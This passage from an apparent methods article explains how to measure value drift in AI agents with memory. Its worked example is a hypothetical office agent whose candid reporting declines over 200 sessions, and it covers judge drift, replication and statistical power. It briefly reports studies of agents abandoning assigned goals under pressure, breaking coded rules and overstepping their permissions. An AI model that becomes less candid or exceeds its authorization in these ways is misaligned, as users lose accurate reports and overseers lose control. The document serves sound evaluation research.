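If the three accuracies were 60, 75 and 95 percent, the agent would lose 15 points because it doesn't find its notes, 20 because the notes lack the answer, and 5 because it answers wrongly even when given the facts. Zhu and colleagues present this breakdown as a guide to which part needs repair, not as an exact account of causes.

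AgingBench measures reliability rather than values, and all its questions have correct answers. A trade-off between candour and speed has no correct answer, but an oracle, which supplies the relevant facts, can still help to interpret a test of values. The office experimenters could give both the day-one and the late agent the original budget, placed among other figures so that it doesn't stand out. If the day-one agent stays at 80 percent and the late agent rises from 75 to 79, the late agent had mostly lost the facts it failed to report. If the late agent stays at 75, it has the facts and leaves them out, which is much closer to value drift.

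### Wording and answer order

If a test battery has only one version of each question, its scores also reflect how the agent reacts to that wording. Any constant effect of the wording on candour cancels when checkpoints are compared, but an effect that changes between checkpoints doesn't. For example, the phrase "quick summary" might appear in the agent's notes and make it less candid only in scenarios that use those words.

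The remedy is to sample wordings as well as answers. Suppose the office agent's drop in candour varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. A study with one wording has all of that uncertainty, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce it. Using ten wordings reduces it to 4/√10, or about 1.3 points. *ContextEcho* used ten wordings for each of its rule-scored formatting tests, but only one response per question for most of its identity tests.

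The order of answer options can distort results even more. Suppose that in a multiple-choice version of the office battery, the day-one agent chooses the candid option 85 percent of the time when it comes first and 75 percent when it comes second. The late agent does so 90 and 60 percent of the time. On average, candour has fallen from 80 to 75 percent. Experimenters who always put the candid option first would see a rise of 5 percentage points, and those who always put it second would see a fall of 15. Each scenario should therefore appear equally often in both orders at every checkpoint. The growing preference for the first option is also a change in the agent, but not in how much it values candour.

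Research on questionnaires suggests that results are more likely to stay stable when a test is reworded than to agree with results from a different kind of test. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave a 44-item personality questionnaire to 100 simulated personas before and after 11 life events, using eight models. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the pattern of changes stayed similar, with correlations of 0.825 to 0.956. The changes matched the personas' decisions in concrete scenarios better in some models than in others. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) found a comparable problem with values. In five small open-weight models, preferences inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from long answers, and two kinds of long answer agreed only weakly with each other. An office agent whose reports grow longer over 200 sessions could therefore seem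 to have acquired new values when only the length of its reports had changed.

*Stick to your Role!* (2024) tested values across contexts before these studies did. It repeated a standard value questionnaire after simulated conversations on different topics and added behavioural tasks. It measured both rank-order stability (whether personas keep their positions relative to one another) and ipsative stability (whether one persona keeps its own values in the same order). Neither measure would reveal a drift that lowered every agent's candour equally without changing the order of any agent's values, so the office experimenters also need the absolute rate of candid behaviour.

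Before relying on a test battery, researchers can check that its score changes when it should and stays steady otherwise. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) includes such a check for a measure of how memories affect a model's reasoning. Prefixes of filler words, blank space or punctuation should cause no drift, and short accounts of events such as bereavement or job loss should cause a lot. For the office agent, the negative control could be a note about the printer, and the positive control a note instructing it never to upset the client. If the second note doesn't lower the score, a stable score over 200 sessions is little evidence that the agent hasn't drifted.

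### What the judge adds to the score

Two reasonable scorers can disagree about whether an answer is candid. Saebo and colleagues used pattern matching to check whether the agents' code followed the rule they were given, and also had Gemini 3 Flash look for explicitly intentional violations. When the rule was to write passwords into the code, the pattern matching showed GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 breaking it increasingly often, even without pressure, but Gemini found no corresponding intent. The researchers suspect that the models were failing to follow the rule rather than favouring security. This is plausible because the pattern matching counted any code without one of the listed passwords as a violation, whatever the reason.

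The judge's strictness also affects the measured rate of drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, lenient scoring lowered the share of personas judged to drift to 0.8 percent for GPT-4o and 2.4 percent for Gemma-4-E4B, less than half the rates under strict scoring. If a judge became more lenient halfway through a study, the resulting change in the measured rate could be larger than the drift itself.

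The judge should also not know which answers come from the old agent. In *ContextEcho*, the judge saw only the question and the response. Different judges' scores correlated at 0.75, but their agreement on exact scores was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hiding the labels may not be enough, because the answers themselves can reveal their source. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* hid the prompts from its scorer, but a classifier could still identify the experimental condition from the masked replies 55.6 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance. Mentions of clients or abbreviations from its notes might similarly identify an old office agent. Experimenters can remove names and dates, but removing the agent's style would change the answers.

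### Detecting a changed judge with anchors

A judge is often a hosted model, so its provider can change it without notice, just as it can change the agent's own model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to tell a worse product from a changed judge. It relies on an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with human scores:

1. Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside the anchors, 200 in the main experiments, and uses them for nothing else.
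2. The judge scores them all, and the average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
3. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five ordinary items.
4. An e-process, a running measure of evidence that the team may check at any time, tracks whether the gap has moved away from the baseline. Another tracks whether the product's scores have fallen.
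5. If only the product's measure raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchors raise one before the product's alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is that the judge changed.

The method works because the anchors never change. A decline in the product can't affect them, so apart from chance, only a different judge can change the gap. When both alarms go off together, Li blames the judge, because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable. A real decline at the same time would go unreported until the team has dealt with the judge.

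Li tested this on ratings of assistant replies, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of 1,200 items. The method detected the replacement in 60 of 60 runs, but these were random versions of a single staged replacement, not 60 different updates. Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97 percent for the same case. On a second dataset, of summaries, the method detected the replacement in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, it detected the replacement in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

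The new judge's average scores ranged from 1 point lower to 7 points higher than the old judge's on a 100-point scale, depending on the quality being rated. That is about the size of the smallest drift of interest in the office experiment. The median delay before detection was 498 items, or two to three checkpoints of 200 answers each.

The method never attributed the change in scores to the product in these runs, but Li points out that this was partly guaranteed, because the new judge was mostly more lenient and the product's alarm responds only to falling scores. A more demanding test used a stricter scoring prompt, which made the product look worse. With a window of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant replies and in all 120 on the summaries. The anchors must also be frequent enough to trigger their alarm in time. In a test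 with an artificially harsher judge, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs when it used the smaller and slower anchor set.

Li compared the method with a common practice, running a z-test on the most recent anchor scores after every new one. A z-test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and each test here had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With one anchor per five items, the test ran about 240 times per stream. It raised a false alarm in 75 percent of unchanged streams of replies and 67 percent of unchanged streams of summaries.

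For the office agent, the anchors would be 200 old reports that people have labelled as candid or not. They should come from several agents and include late sessions as well as day one, because a new judge might treat an old agent's terse reports differently from a new agent's fuller ones.

### Changes that an average conceals

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what happens to individual scores when a new version of a judge arrives. They had three pairs of open-weight models score the same research proposals in machine learning. They distinguish three kinds of change:

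| What changes | How it appears | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Scores rise or fall, but the order of the items stays the same | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Order | Some items change places | Rescore all items with one judge, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mainly because of a uniform shift in its scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. A team that looked only at the average would have concluded that Mistral-Small had become more lenient. The same model still distinguished good from bad in code reviews, so the experimenters would have to test a judge for the office experiment on office reports.

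Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. A change of judge like this could exaggerate a decline in the office agent. If its late reports are somewhat weaker than its early ones, the new judge would mark them down further. Comparing the old agent with a fresh one on the same day removes a shift in scores that is the same for every report, but not one that depends on the report's quality.

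Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before anyone uses a new judge. It checks first for a loss of resolution, then for a change of order, then for a change of origin. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but later applied them unchanged to two pairs of hosted models. The size of a shift on the anchors does not reliably predict its size elsewhere. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on 48 anchors but 0.11, and compatible with zero, on a wider set of proposals. The shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set. The audit is therefore better for deciding whether a judge is usable than for correcting an estimate of drift by a few points.

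If the office experimenters can wait for results, it is simpler to keep every answer and have one judge score them all at the end, in random order and without dates. An open-weight judge run on their own computer can't change during scoring. It can still be wrong about what counts as candid, particularly in the late agent's style, so people should label a random sample of answers from every checkpoint and compare the judge's errors on early and late answers.

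## Replicate runs and the unit of replication

If the office experimenters repeated all 200 sessions from the beginning with a second agent, it would probably not end up exactly where the first one did. A fall from 80 to 75 percent candid answers in one agent is therefore weak evidence that agents with this set-up tend to become less candid. To support that claim, the experimenters need several runs and must estimate the uncertainty from the differences between runs rather than from the number of answers.

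### Three levels of variation

Scores can vary at three levels:

- Repeated answers from one state. The experimenters fork the agent at session 200 and give each fork the same scenario. The answers differ only by sampling noise.
- Repeated runs of one set-up. Several agents start from the same saved state and get the same tasks in the same order. Chance differences in their early wording get into their notes and affect later sessions.
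- Different histories. The agents also have different users, tasks and events, as they would in real use.

Collecting more answers from a run reduces only the uncertainty from variation between answers. Repeating the run with the same sequence of tasks also reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs, but it can't show what would have happened with another user.

### How early differences grow

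Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much the results of identical coding agents vary between runs. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 software problems, 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread, and in one harness it lowered the share of problems that the model DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

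The researchers also looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same problem differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median was token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B began both with the same 93 tokens. It then planned to search for a particular class in the code in one attempt, and to check the source code more generally in the other. In the first attempt it searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

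These figures probably understate how far agents with memory can diverge. Every attempt started fresh, so an odd choice of words in one problem couldn't affect the next. The spread between runs is no larger than chance would produce with 500 independent attempts, about 2 points at these success rates. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the differences, but they did not test this, and their harnesses never summarised the context. Copies of an agent that writes notes can also diverge because one may record a user's request and another may not.

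Ecologists have met the same problem in aquariums. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) quotes Whittaker, who found that aquariums kept under supposedly identical conditions differed far more than he expected, and that the differences usually grew during the experiment.

The office experimenters can check for such growth by comparing their runs' scores at each checkpoint. On day one the agents are identical, so their scores should differ only by sampling noise, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Suppose the standard deviation of the scores is 3.5 points at session 100 and 4.9 at session 200. Subtracting the noise variance (2.8 squared) from the variance of the scores and taking the square root gives a between-run standard deviation of about 2 points at session 100 and 4 at session 200. The average can stay at 80 percent while this happens,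 if some agents become less candid and others more so. A lasting change in either direction is value drift in that agent.

### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

*ICC* = *σ*²(between) / (*σ*²(between) + *σ*²(within))

The intraclass correlation is 0 if members of the same group are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 if all members of a group are identical. Its practical meaning depends on what the groups are.

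*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) treats repeated attempts at one question as a group. The researchers mostly ran 64 attempts per question on two benchmarks, GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from about 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. On GAIA's hardest level, it was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5. The researchers interpret the higher value as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent.

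The ICC also depends on how much the questions differ, so that interpretation is wrong. The published figures imply a within-question variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on a given question varied more between attempts. GPT-4o's ICC is low because its accuracy was only 6.6 percent, which left little difference between questions.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, grouped runs by configuration instead. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. The researchers varied the information, reasoning, self-checking, time and model size, which gave 432 configurations for each of four tasks, and ran each configuration five times. In 42 percent of the configurations, the agent finished some runs but not others. On the three tasks where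 the specialist model was the better choice, differences between configurations explained 39.4 percent of the variance in the scores of completed runs, or 46.1 percent when only genuine attempts were counted. The remaining variance was between runs of the same configuration.

If the ICC of a single run is 0.46, the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.81, which is why Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five. But their configurations differed a lot: some agents had a full recipe for the task and others had no help. So five runs may be far too few to detect a drift of 5 points.

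For the office agent, the groups are runs and the members are answers. If a candid answer counts as 1 and any other as 0, the total variance of single answers is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With a between-run standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the variance between runs is 0.04² = 0.0016, so the ICC is 0.0016 / 0.16 = 0.01. Even an ICC this small matters a great deal when each run contributes 200 answers.

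### Many answers from few runs

Pseudoreplication means testing for an effect as if the measurements were independent replicates when they are not. In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster 1 metre deep in a lake than 10 metres deep, and puts eight bags of leaves at one spot at each depth. A significant difference would show only that the two spots differ, since two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

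Taking more samples makes the error from pseudoreplication worse. Hurlbert imagines a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. A researcher sprays one half of a field, where there happen to be 52 beetles per square metre, and leaves the other half, which has 50, unsprayed. With 3 samples from each half, the test gives a false positive 6 percent of the time, and with 300 samples, 88 percent of the time. If the researcher sprays randomly chosen small plots instead, the false-positive rate stays at 5 percent however many plots there are. Hurlbert surveyed published field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 48 percent of those that used statistical tests.

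Suppose the office experimenters complete five runs from the same starting state, which they have tested often enough to be sure that its candour is 80 percent. At session 200 they collect 200 answers from each run, and the runs score 68.5, 72.5, 75, 77.5 and 81.5 percent, an average of 75. If they pool the 1,000 answers and use the day-one rate in the usual formula, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 72.5 to 77.5 percent, which looks like clear evidence of a decline.

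But a run's score varies for two reasons, the 4-point differences between runs and the 2.8 points of sampling noise. The standard error of the average of five runs is therefore

√((4² + 2.8²)/5) = 2.2 points

The experimenters don't need to know the 4 points in advance. Hurlbert advises using a single number for each experimental unit, which here is the score of each run. The five scores have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and dividing by √5 again gives a standard error of 2.2. Because five scores estimate the spread only roughly, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78. The interval now runs from 68.9 to 81.1 percent and includes the starting rate of 80.

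The ICC leads to the same result. Pooling *m* answers from each run understates the variance by a factor called the design effect:

*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC* = 1 + 199 × 0.01 ≈ 3

The true standard error is √3, or about 1.7, times the naive one. Experimenters who used the naive standard error would report a change in about 26 percent of experiments where the average had not changed, instead of 5 percent.

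The same 1,000 answers are worth more if they come from more runs:

| Runs | Answers per run | Naive standard error | Correct standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Even with unlimited answers, five runs would give a standard error of 1.8 points, no better than ten runs with 100 answers each.

Treating successive checkpoints as independent is another form of the error, which Hurlbert calls temporal pseudoreplication. If an agent writes a misleading note in session 30, the note may lower the agent's score at every later checkpoint, so ten low scores in a row could result from one event.

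The extreme case is exact repetition. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that a test that counts identical repetitions as independent can produce an arbitrarily small *p*-value. Suppose an agent becomes less candid in six scenarios and more candid in two, which gives a *p*-value of 0.29. If the experimenters run the same test five times at temperature 0, get identical answers and count them all, they have 30 changes toward less candor, 10 toward more, and a *p*-value of 0.002.

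Psychological research that uses language models in place of people also risks this error. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one model may be independent draws but are not equivalent to answers from different participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises basing sample size on independent units, such as runs, rather than on the number of answers.

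### The unit depends on the claim

Pooling repeated attempts can make an interval too narrow or too wide, depending on the claim. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. For claims about new problems of the same kind, the interval from pooling each model's 495 attempts was about half as wide as it should have been. For claims about only those 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because it treated lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

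The office experimenters likewise have to decide what they want to make a claim about:

| Claim | Unit of replication |
| --- | --- |
| This particular agent is less candid than it was on day one | Answer |
| Agents with this set-up become less candid on this sequence of tasks | Run |
| Agents with this set-up become less candid in office work generally | History |

A user with a single agent may care only about the first claim. Forks from day one and session 200 can support it without further runs, although the experimenters still need a fresh-context control to rule out a change in the model service. Hurlbert accepts experiments without replication, for example when replication would be very expensive or the expected effect is large, but he objects to statistical tests that make their results look more rigorous than they are. Twenty years later, he added in a reply to a critic that valid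 tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments.

For the third claim, each run should have its own tasks and user. Suppose candour varies between task sequences with a standard deviation of 3 points, in addition to the 4 points between runs of the same sequence. Five runs of one sequence give a standard error of √(3² + 4²/5 + 2.8²/5), or 3.7 points. If each run has a different sequence, all three terms are divided by five and the standard error falls to 2.6 points.

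### Ten memories instead of one

Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, show how misleading one history can be. Their agent drove a car in a simple traffic simulator, where GPT-4o mini chose an action, such as slowing down, once per second. The agent first stored its experiences from eight warm-up episodes. The researchers then froze these memories and tested the agent in 100 new episodes with merging traffic. They tried two memory systems that retrieve similar past situations. Their own version of an existing system, DiLu, searches text descriptions, while a new system, TG-Mem, stores episodes as graphs.

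With the first pool, both memory systems seemed to help. The agent avoided a collision in 67 percent of episodes with DiLu and 66 percent with TG-Mem, compared with 51 percent without memory. All conditions used the same 100 episodes, and the gain for TG-Mem was statistically significant.

The researchers then repeated the warm-up with nine other pools of eight episodes. The collision-free rate fell to between 11 and 37 percent with DiLu and between 8 and 48 percent with TG-Mem. Each system beat the agent without memory in only one pool of ten, the first. If memory were at least as likely to help as to harm, the probability of it helping in no more than one pool of ten would be at most 11/1,024, or about 1 percent. Across all ten pools, the average effect of each system was about −0.20, with confidence intervals from roughly −0.30 to −0.10. The first test was valid for its own pool, but a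 hundred test episodes can't show how a different set of eight warm-up episodes would have affected the agent.

A third kind of memory, which condensed each pool into at most eight rules that the agent saw before every decision, gave consistent results for longer. It scored 97 to 98 percent on the first five pools, so its score seemed not to depend on the pool. On five fresh pools it scored 98, 33, 3, 78 and 23 percent. Five histories are much better than one, but they can still give a misleading result. Given that the memory scored at least 97 percent on six of the ten pools, the chance that the first five would all be among those six was only about 1 in 42.

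Jia and Li also replaced the memories with irrelevant filler of about the same length as TG-Mem's prompts, and the agent avoided collisions in 80 percent of episodes, significantly more than with either retrieval system on its best pool. Other fillers scored 59 to 73 percent, which was not clearly different from the two systems on their best pools. The 80 percent filler made the agent brake more often in the first few seconds. A single sentence telling it to drive defensively raised the rate to 98 percent, as did a program that always slowed down. Caution therefore raised the score regardless of its cause. Neutral notes could affect the office agent's candour in a similar way, so one set of them is not enough.

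A second test comes closer to value drift because the agent had to trade safety against progress. The car ahead sometimes tapped its brakes twice and then braked hard. With DiLu's first pool, the agent crashed every time this happened. With the second pool, it never crashed but always drove too slowly to complete the episode, even when the car ahead drove normally. The same model with the same memory system became reckless or overly cautious depending on which eight episodes it had experienced.

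It is unclear how far this applies to other agents. All the decisive comparisons used GPT-4o mini in one simulator, and ten pools give only a rough estimate of the average effect. The histories were also short, at eight warm-up episodes. With 40 episodes, DiLu scored 54 and 60 percent with two pools, much closer together than the 67 and 28 percent with the corresponding short pools. An agent with 200 past sessions might therefore depend less on any one of them, unless its early sessions affect what it does and stores later.

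### The bias of a one-sided drift score

Differences between runs can also create apparent drift through the way a score is calculated. The score used by Arike and colleagues counts movement towards the assigned goal as zero, so it is positive on average even without drift. To calculate this bias, suppose that baseline and pressured runs vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.10. The baseline result minus the pressured one, *D*, then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

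*s* = √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.141

If *D* is normally distributed, half the differences are negative and count as zero. The positive half have an average of *s*√(2/π), or 0.113. The expected score is half of that:

*E*[max(0, *D*)] = *s*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4*s* = 0.056

Running more pairs makes the estimate of 0.056 more precise but doesn't remove this bias. With 20 pairs, the average would typically be about three standard errors above zero, so a test against zero would usually detect drift in an agent that hadn't drifted.

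The bias can't explain the large effects in the original experiment. When the prompt only stated the goal and the agents came under pressure to abandon it, the scores were 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to maximise profit. The bias nearly disappears at that size because few differences are negative. With the same noise, a true drift of 0.25 would give an expected score of 0.252. A true drift of 0.05, the smallest drift of interest for the office agent, would give 0.085, only 0.029 more than the expected score with no drift.

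The bias also varies between models because it grows with noise. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs had varied as in the example, about half of its 240 scores for investment decisions would have been positive instead of zero, so they must have varied much less. A noisier model with equally little drift would have scored higher and looked less faithful to its goal.

A signed average avoids the bias, and experimenters who care only about drift in one direction can apply a one-sided test to it. They should also report the spread between runs, because an average of zero could mean that no agent changed or that half drifted in each direction.

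## Statistical power for a small, slow change

With five runs, the office experimenters got an interval from 68.9 to 81.1 percent, so they couldn't tell a 5-point fall from no change. The number of runs they need depends on how much results vary between runs and on how small a drift they want to detect.

### Runs per arm

The five runs had only a known starting rate for comparison. A stronger design has two arms, or groups of runs, that differ in one respect. Suppose the agents in both arms keep notes for 200 sessions, but the simulated user thanks them for upbeat reports in only one arm. Because all the agents carry memory, runs within each arm will differ from one another. A run's final score has a variance of 0.0016 from differences between runs and 0.16/200 = 0.0008 from sampling. The total, *V*, is 0.0024, giving a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

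With *n* runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2*V*/*n*). For 80 percent power, the true difference *δ* must be 2.8 standard errors, so

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *V* / *δ*²

Detecting a drift of 5 points requires 2 × 7.84 × 0.0024/0.0025 = 15.1 runs per arm, which rounds up to 16. Detecting a drift half that size requires about four times as many runs.

| Drift to detect | Runs per arm, 200 answers each | Runs per arm, unlimited answers |
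| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 4 | 3 |
| 5 points | 16 | 11 |
| 3 points | 42 | 28 |
| 2 points | 95 | 63 |

Five runs per arm can reliably detect only drifts of about 8.7 points or more. If the true drift is 5 points, the difference between arms will be significant about 36 percent of the time. Any significant difference will also overestimate the drift, because the threshold for significance is 6.1 points.

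These figures are normal approximations, which treat the spread between runs as known. A t-test estimates the spread from the data and needs about one more run per arm than the unrounded formula gives, so 16 runs per arm is still about right for detecting a 5-point drift. The correction matters more in small studies. With five runs per arm, it raises the smallest detectable drift from 8.7 to about 9.9 points.

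Bjarnason and colleagues use the same formula for coding agents. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. In some cases in their table, one run per agent is enough, but only if the standard deviation is already known. Scores across runs passed a normality test in 11 of 12 configurations, although ten runs are too few for the test to reveal much.

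The spread is usually the least certain input to the calculation. If the office experimenters' figure of 4.9 points comes from five pilot runs, its 95 percent interval extends from 2.9 to 14.1 points. They could then need anywhere from 6 to 125 runs per arm to detect an effect of 5 points. Nash, Morgan and colleagues (2021) give a similar warning about planning medical trials from small earlier datasets in *Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time*.

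### Why extra questions can't replace runs

Even with unlimited answers from every agent, the experimenters would need 11 runs per arm to detect a difference of 5 points. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an AI code-editing experiment with a similar limit, set by the number of tasks instead of runs. The experiment ran each of 36 tasks 13 times, giving 468 pairs of results per model. Results from the same task were so alike that, for some models and outcomes, the 468 pairs carried only as much information as 38 independent ones. In one part of the experiment, a change of wording appeared to make a difference of 27.6 points, but that part could reliably detect only differences of 34.9 points or more.

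A fixed number of answers is worth most when it is spread over many runs, but each new run costs another 200 sessions. If a run costs as much as *C* answers, the cheapest design collects about

*m* = √(*C* × 0.16/0.0016) = 10√*C*

answers from each run. The office experimenters' 200 answers are therefore about right if a run costs as much as 400 answers. If it costs as much as 10,000, they should collect 1,000 answers per run, which lowers the number of runs per arm from 16 to 12.

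Some of those answers should come from new scenarios. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, more repeats could not lower it below 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

Some drift studies use very few runs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which examines whether agents overstep their permissions, gave each model four complete attempts per task. Tasks that led to a violation at least once did so in about 83 to 86 percent of attempts, which is good evidence that the same tasks repeatedly lead to violations. But if the office experimenters had four runs per arm, they could detect only a difference of at least two standard deviations, or 9.7 points.

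### What more checkpoints buy

Instead of using only the final scores, the experimenters can fit a line to each run and compare the average slopes of the two arms. Nash and colleagues use this model:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t*ⱼ + *β*₂*g*ᵢ*t*ⱼ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*t*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the score of run *i* at checkpoint *j*, *t*ⱼ is the time, and *g*ᵢ is 1 in the treated arm and 0 in the other. *β*₁ is the average slope without treatment, and *β*₂ is the difference in average slope between the arms. Each run has its own starting level *a*ᵢ, its own deviation from the average slope *b*ᵢ, and noise *ε*ᵢⱼ.

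The office agents are copies of one saved state, so *a*ᵢ is zero. If day one is time 0 and session 200 is time 1, the slope is the change over the whole run. Its variance is

Var(*slope*) = *σ*²(sampling)/Σ*t*ⱼ² + *σ*²(between runs)

Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, derive the sampling part in a more general form. When starting levels differ widely, Σ(*t*ⱼ − *t̄*)² replaces Σ*t*ⱼ². This sum is smaller, so the slope is less precise. For the office agents, with evenly spaced checkpoints of 200 answers each:

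| Checkpoints after day one | Sampling part | Between-run part | Runs per arm to detect 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00080 | 0.0016 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.00064 | 0.0016 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.00036 | 0.0016 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.00021 | 0.0016 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.00011 | 0.0016 | 11 |

More checkpoints reduce the sampling variance, but only more runs average out the between-run variance. Ten checkpoints require 2,000 answers per run. If the experimenters instead collected all 2,000 at session 200, they would need 11 runs per arm rather than 12, and they wouldn't have to assume the change is linear. The main reason to use many checkpoints is therefore to see when the change happens.

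Adding checkpoints helps more than adding agents for finding out which individual agents have drifted. In the simulations in *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, increasing the number of people from 200 to 2,000 barely improved the typical estimate of one person's slope, but adding observations per person did improve it.

*Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* explains that lengthening a study can help more than adding measurements within the same period. *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples* gives an example with three brain scans per person. Detecting a fairly strong correlation with brain change requires 154 people if the scans span two years, 60 if four years, and 43 if six.

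How much the office experiment benefits from longer runs depends on why its runs differ. Suppose the experimenters double the length of each run to 400 sessions and the average drift doubles to 10 points. If each agent drifts at its own steady rate, the spread between runs also doubles, and they need 12 runs per arm, which takes more sessions in total than 16 runs of the original length. If the agents wander at random, the spread grows only by a factor of √2, and 7 runs per arm are enough.

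### Pairing runs and adjusting for the baseline

The calculation so far assumes that every run receives the same sequence of tasks. If each run has its own sequence, and sequences shift candour with a standard deviation of 3 points, *V* rises to 0.0033 and the experimenters need 21 runs per arm. If a sequence affects runs in both arms equally, they can get back to 16 by giving each sequence to one run in each arm and analysing the difference within each pair.

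If the scores in the two arms have a correlation of *ρ*, pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a fraction *ρ*, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's formula gives the same result, but his worked example reports a reduction of a third because of an arithmetic error.

Experimenters can also pair runs by giving them the same random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. Both agents can then get the same simulated client and the same tool failures. Sharing a seed does much less to keep the agents' own wording the same. Bjarnason and colleagues saw attempts diverge even at temperature 0, and once two attempts have diverged, the same random number can select a different word in each because the agents are choosing from different probabilities.

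For identical copies like the office agents, subtracting each run's day-one score only adds noise and would raise the requirement to 21 runs per arm. A baseline is useful when agents already differ at the start, for example because they have served different users. Suppose their starting and final scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.6. Subtraction then leaves 2(1 − 0.6) = 80 percent of the variance in final scores, so the experimenters need 13 runs per arm. Analysis of covariance subtracts only as much of the baseline as helps to predict the final score. It leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent, which reduces the requirement to 10.

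Nash and colleagues treat the baseline as one more outcome and assume that both arms start at the same average level, which is reasonable if the experimenters assigned the runs at random. With a single later checkpoint, this gives the same estimate as analysis of covariance. Both methods require a baseline measured before the treatment. A score from session 20 may already include some of the drift, and adjusting for it would remove that part from the result.

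### Trend, wandering or a new level

The same average change at session 200 can come from different patterns over time. In a directed trend, small changes mostly go the same way. In a random walk, each change is as likely to go up as down and starts from where the last one ended. An agent may also change early and then settle at a new level.

With independent steps of standard deviation *s*, a random walk has a standard deviation of *s*√*T* after *T* sessions. Steps of 0.3 points, far too small to notice singly, therefore give 0.3 × √200 = 4.2 points after 200 sessions. The following invented agents show how the patterns differ:

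| Pattern | Average change after 100, 200 and 400 sessions | Spread between runs at those points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same trend in every run | −2.5, −5, −10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Wandering | 0, 0, 0 | 3.0, 4.2, 6.0 |
| Same new level in every run | −5, −5, −5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Real agents can combine these patterns. If each agent drifts at its own steady rate, the spread between them doubles when the run length doubles. The between-run standard deviations given earlier for the office agents, about 2 points at session 100 and 4 at session 200, fit this pattern better than a random walk, but confirming that would take many runs.

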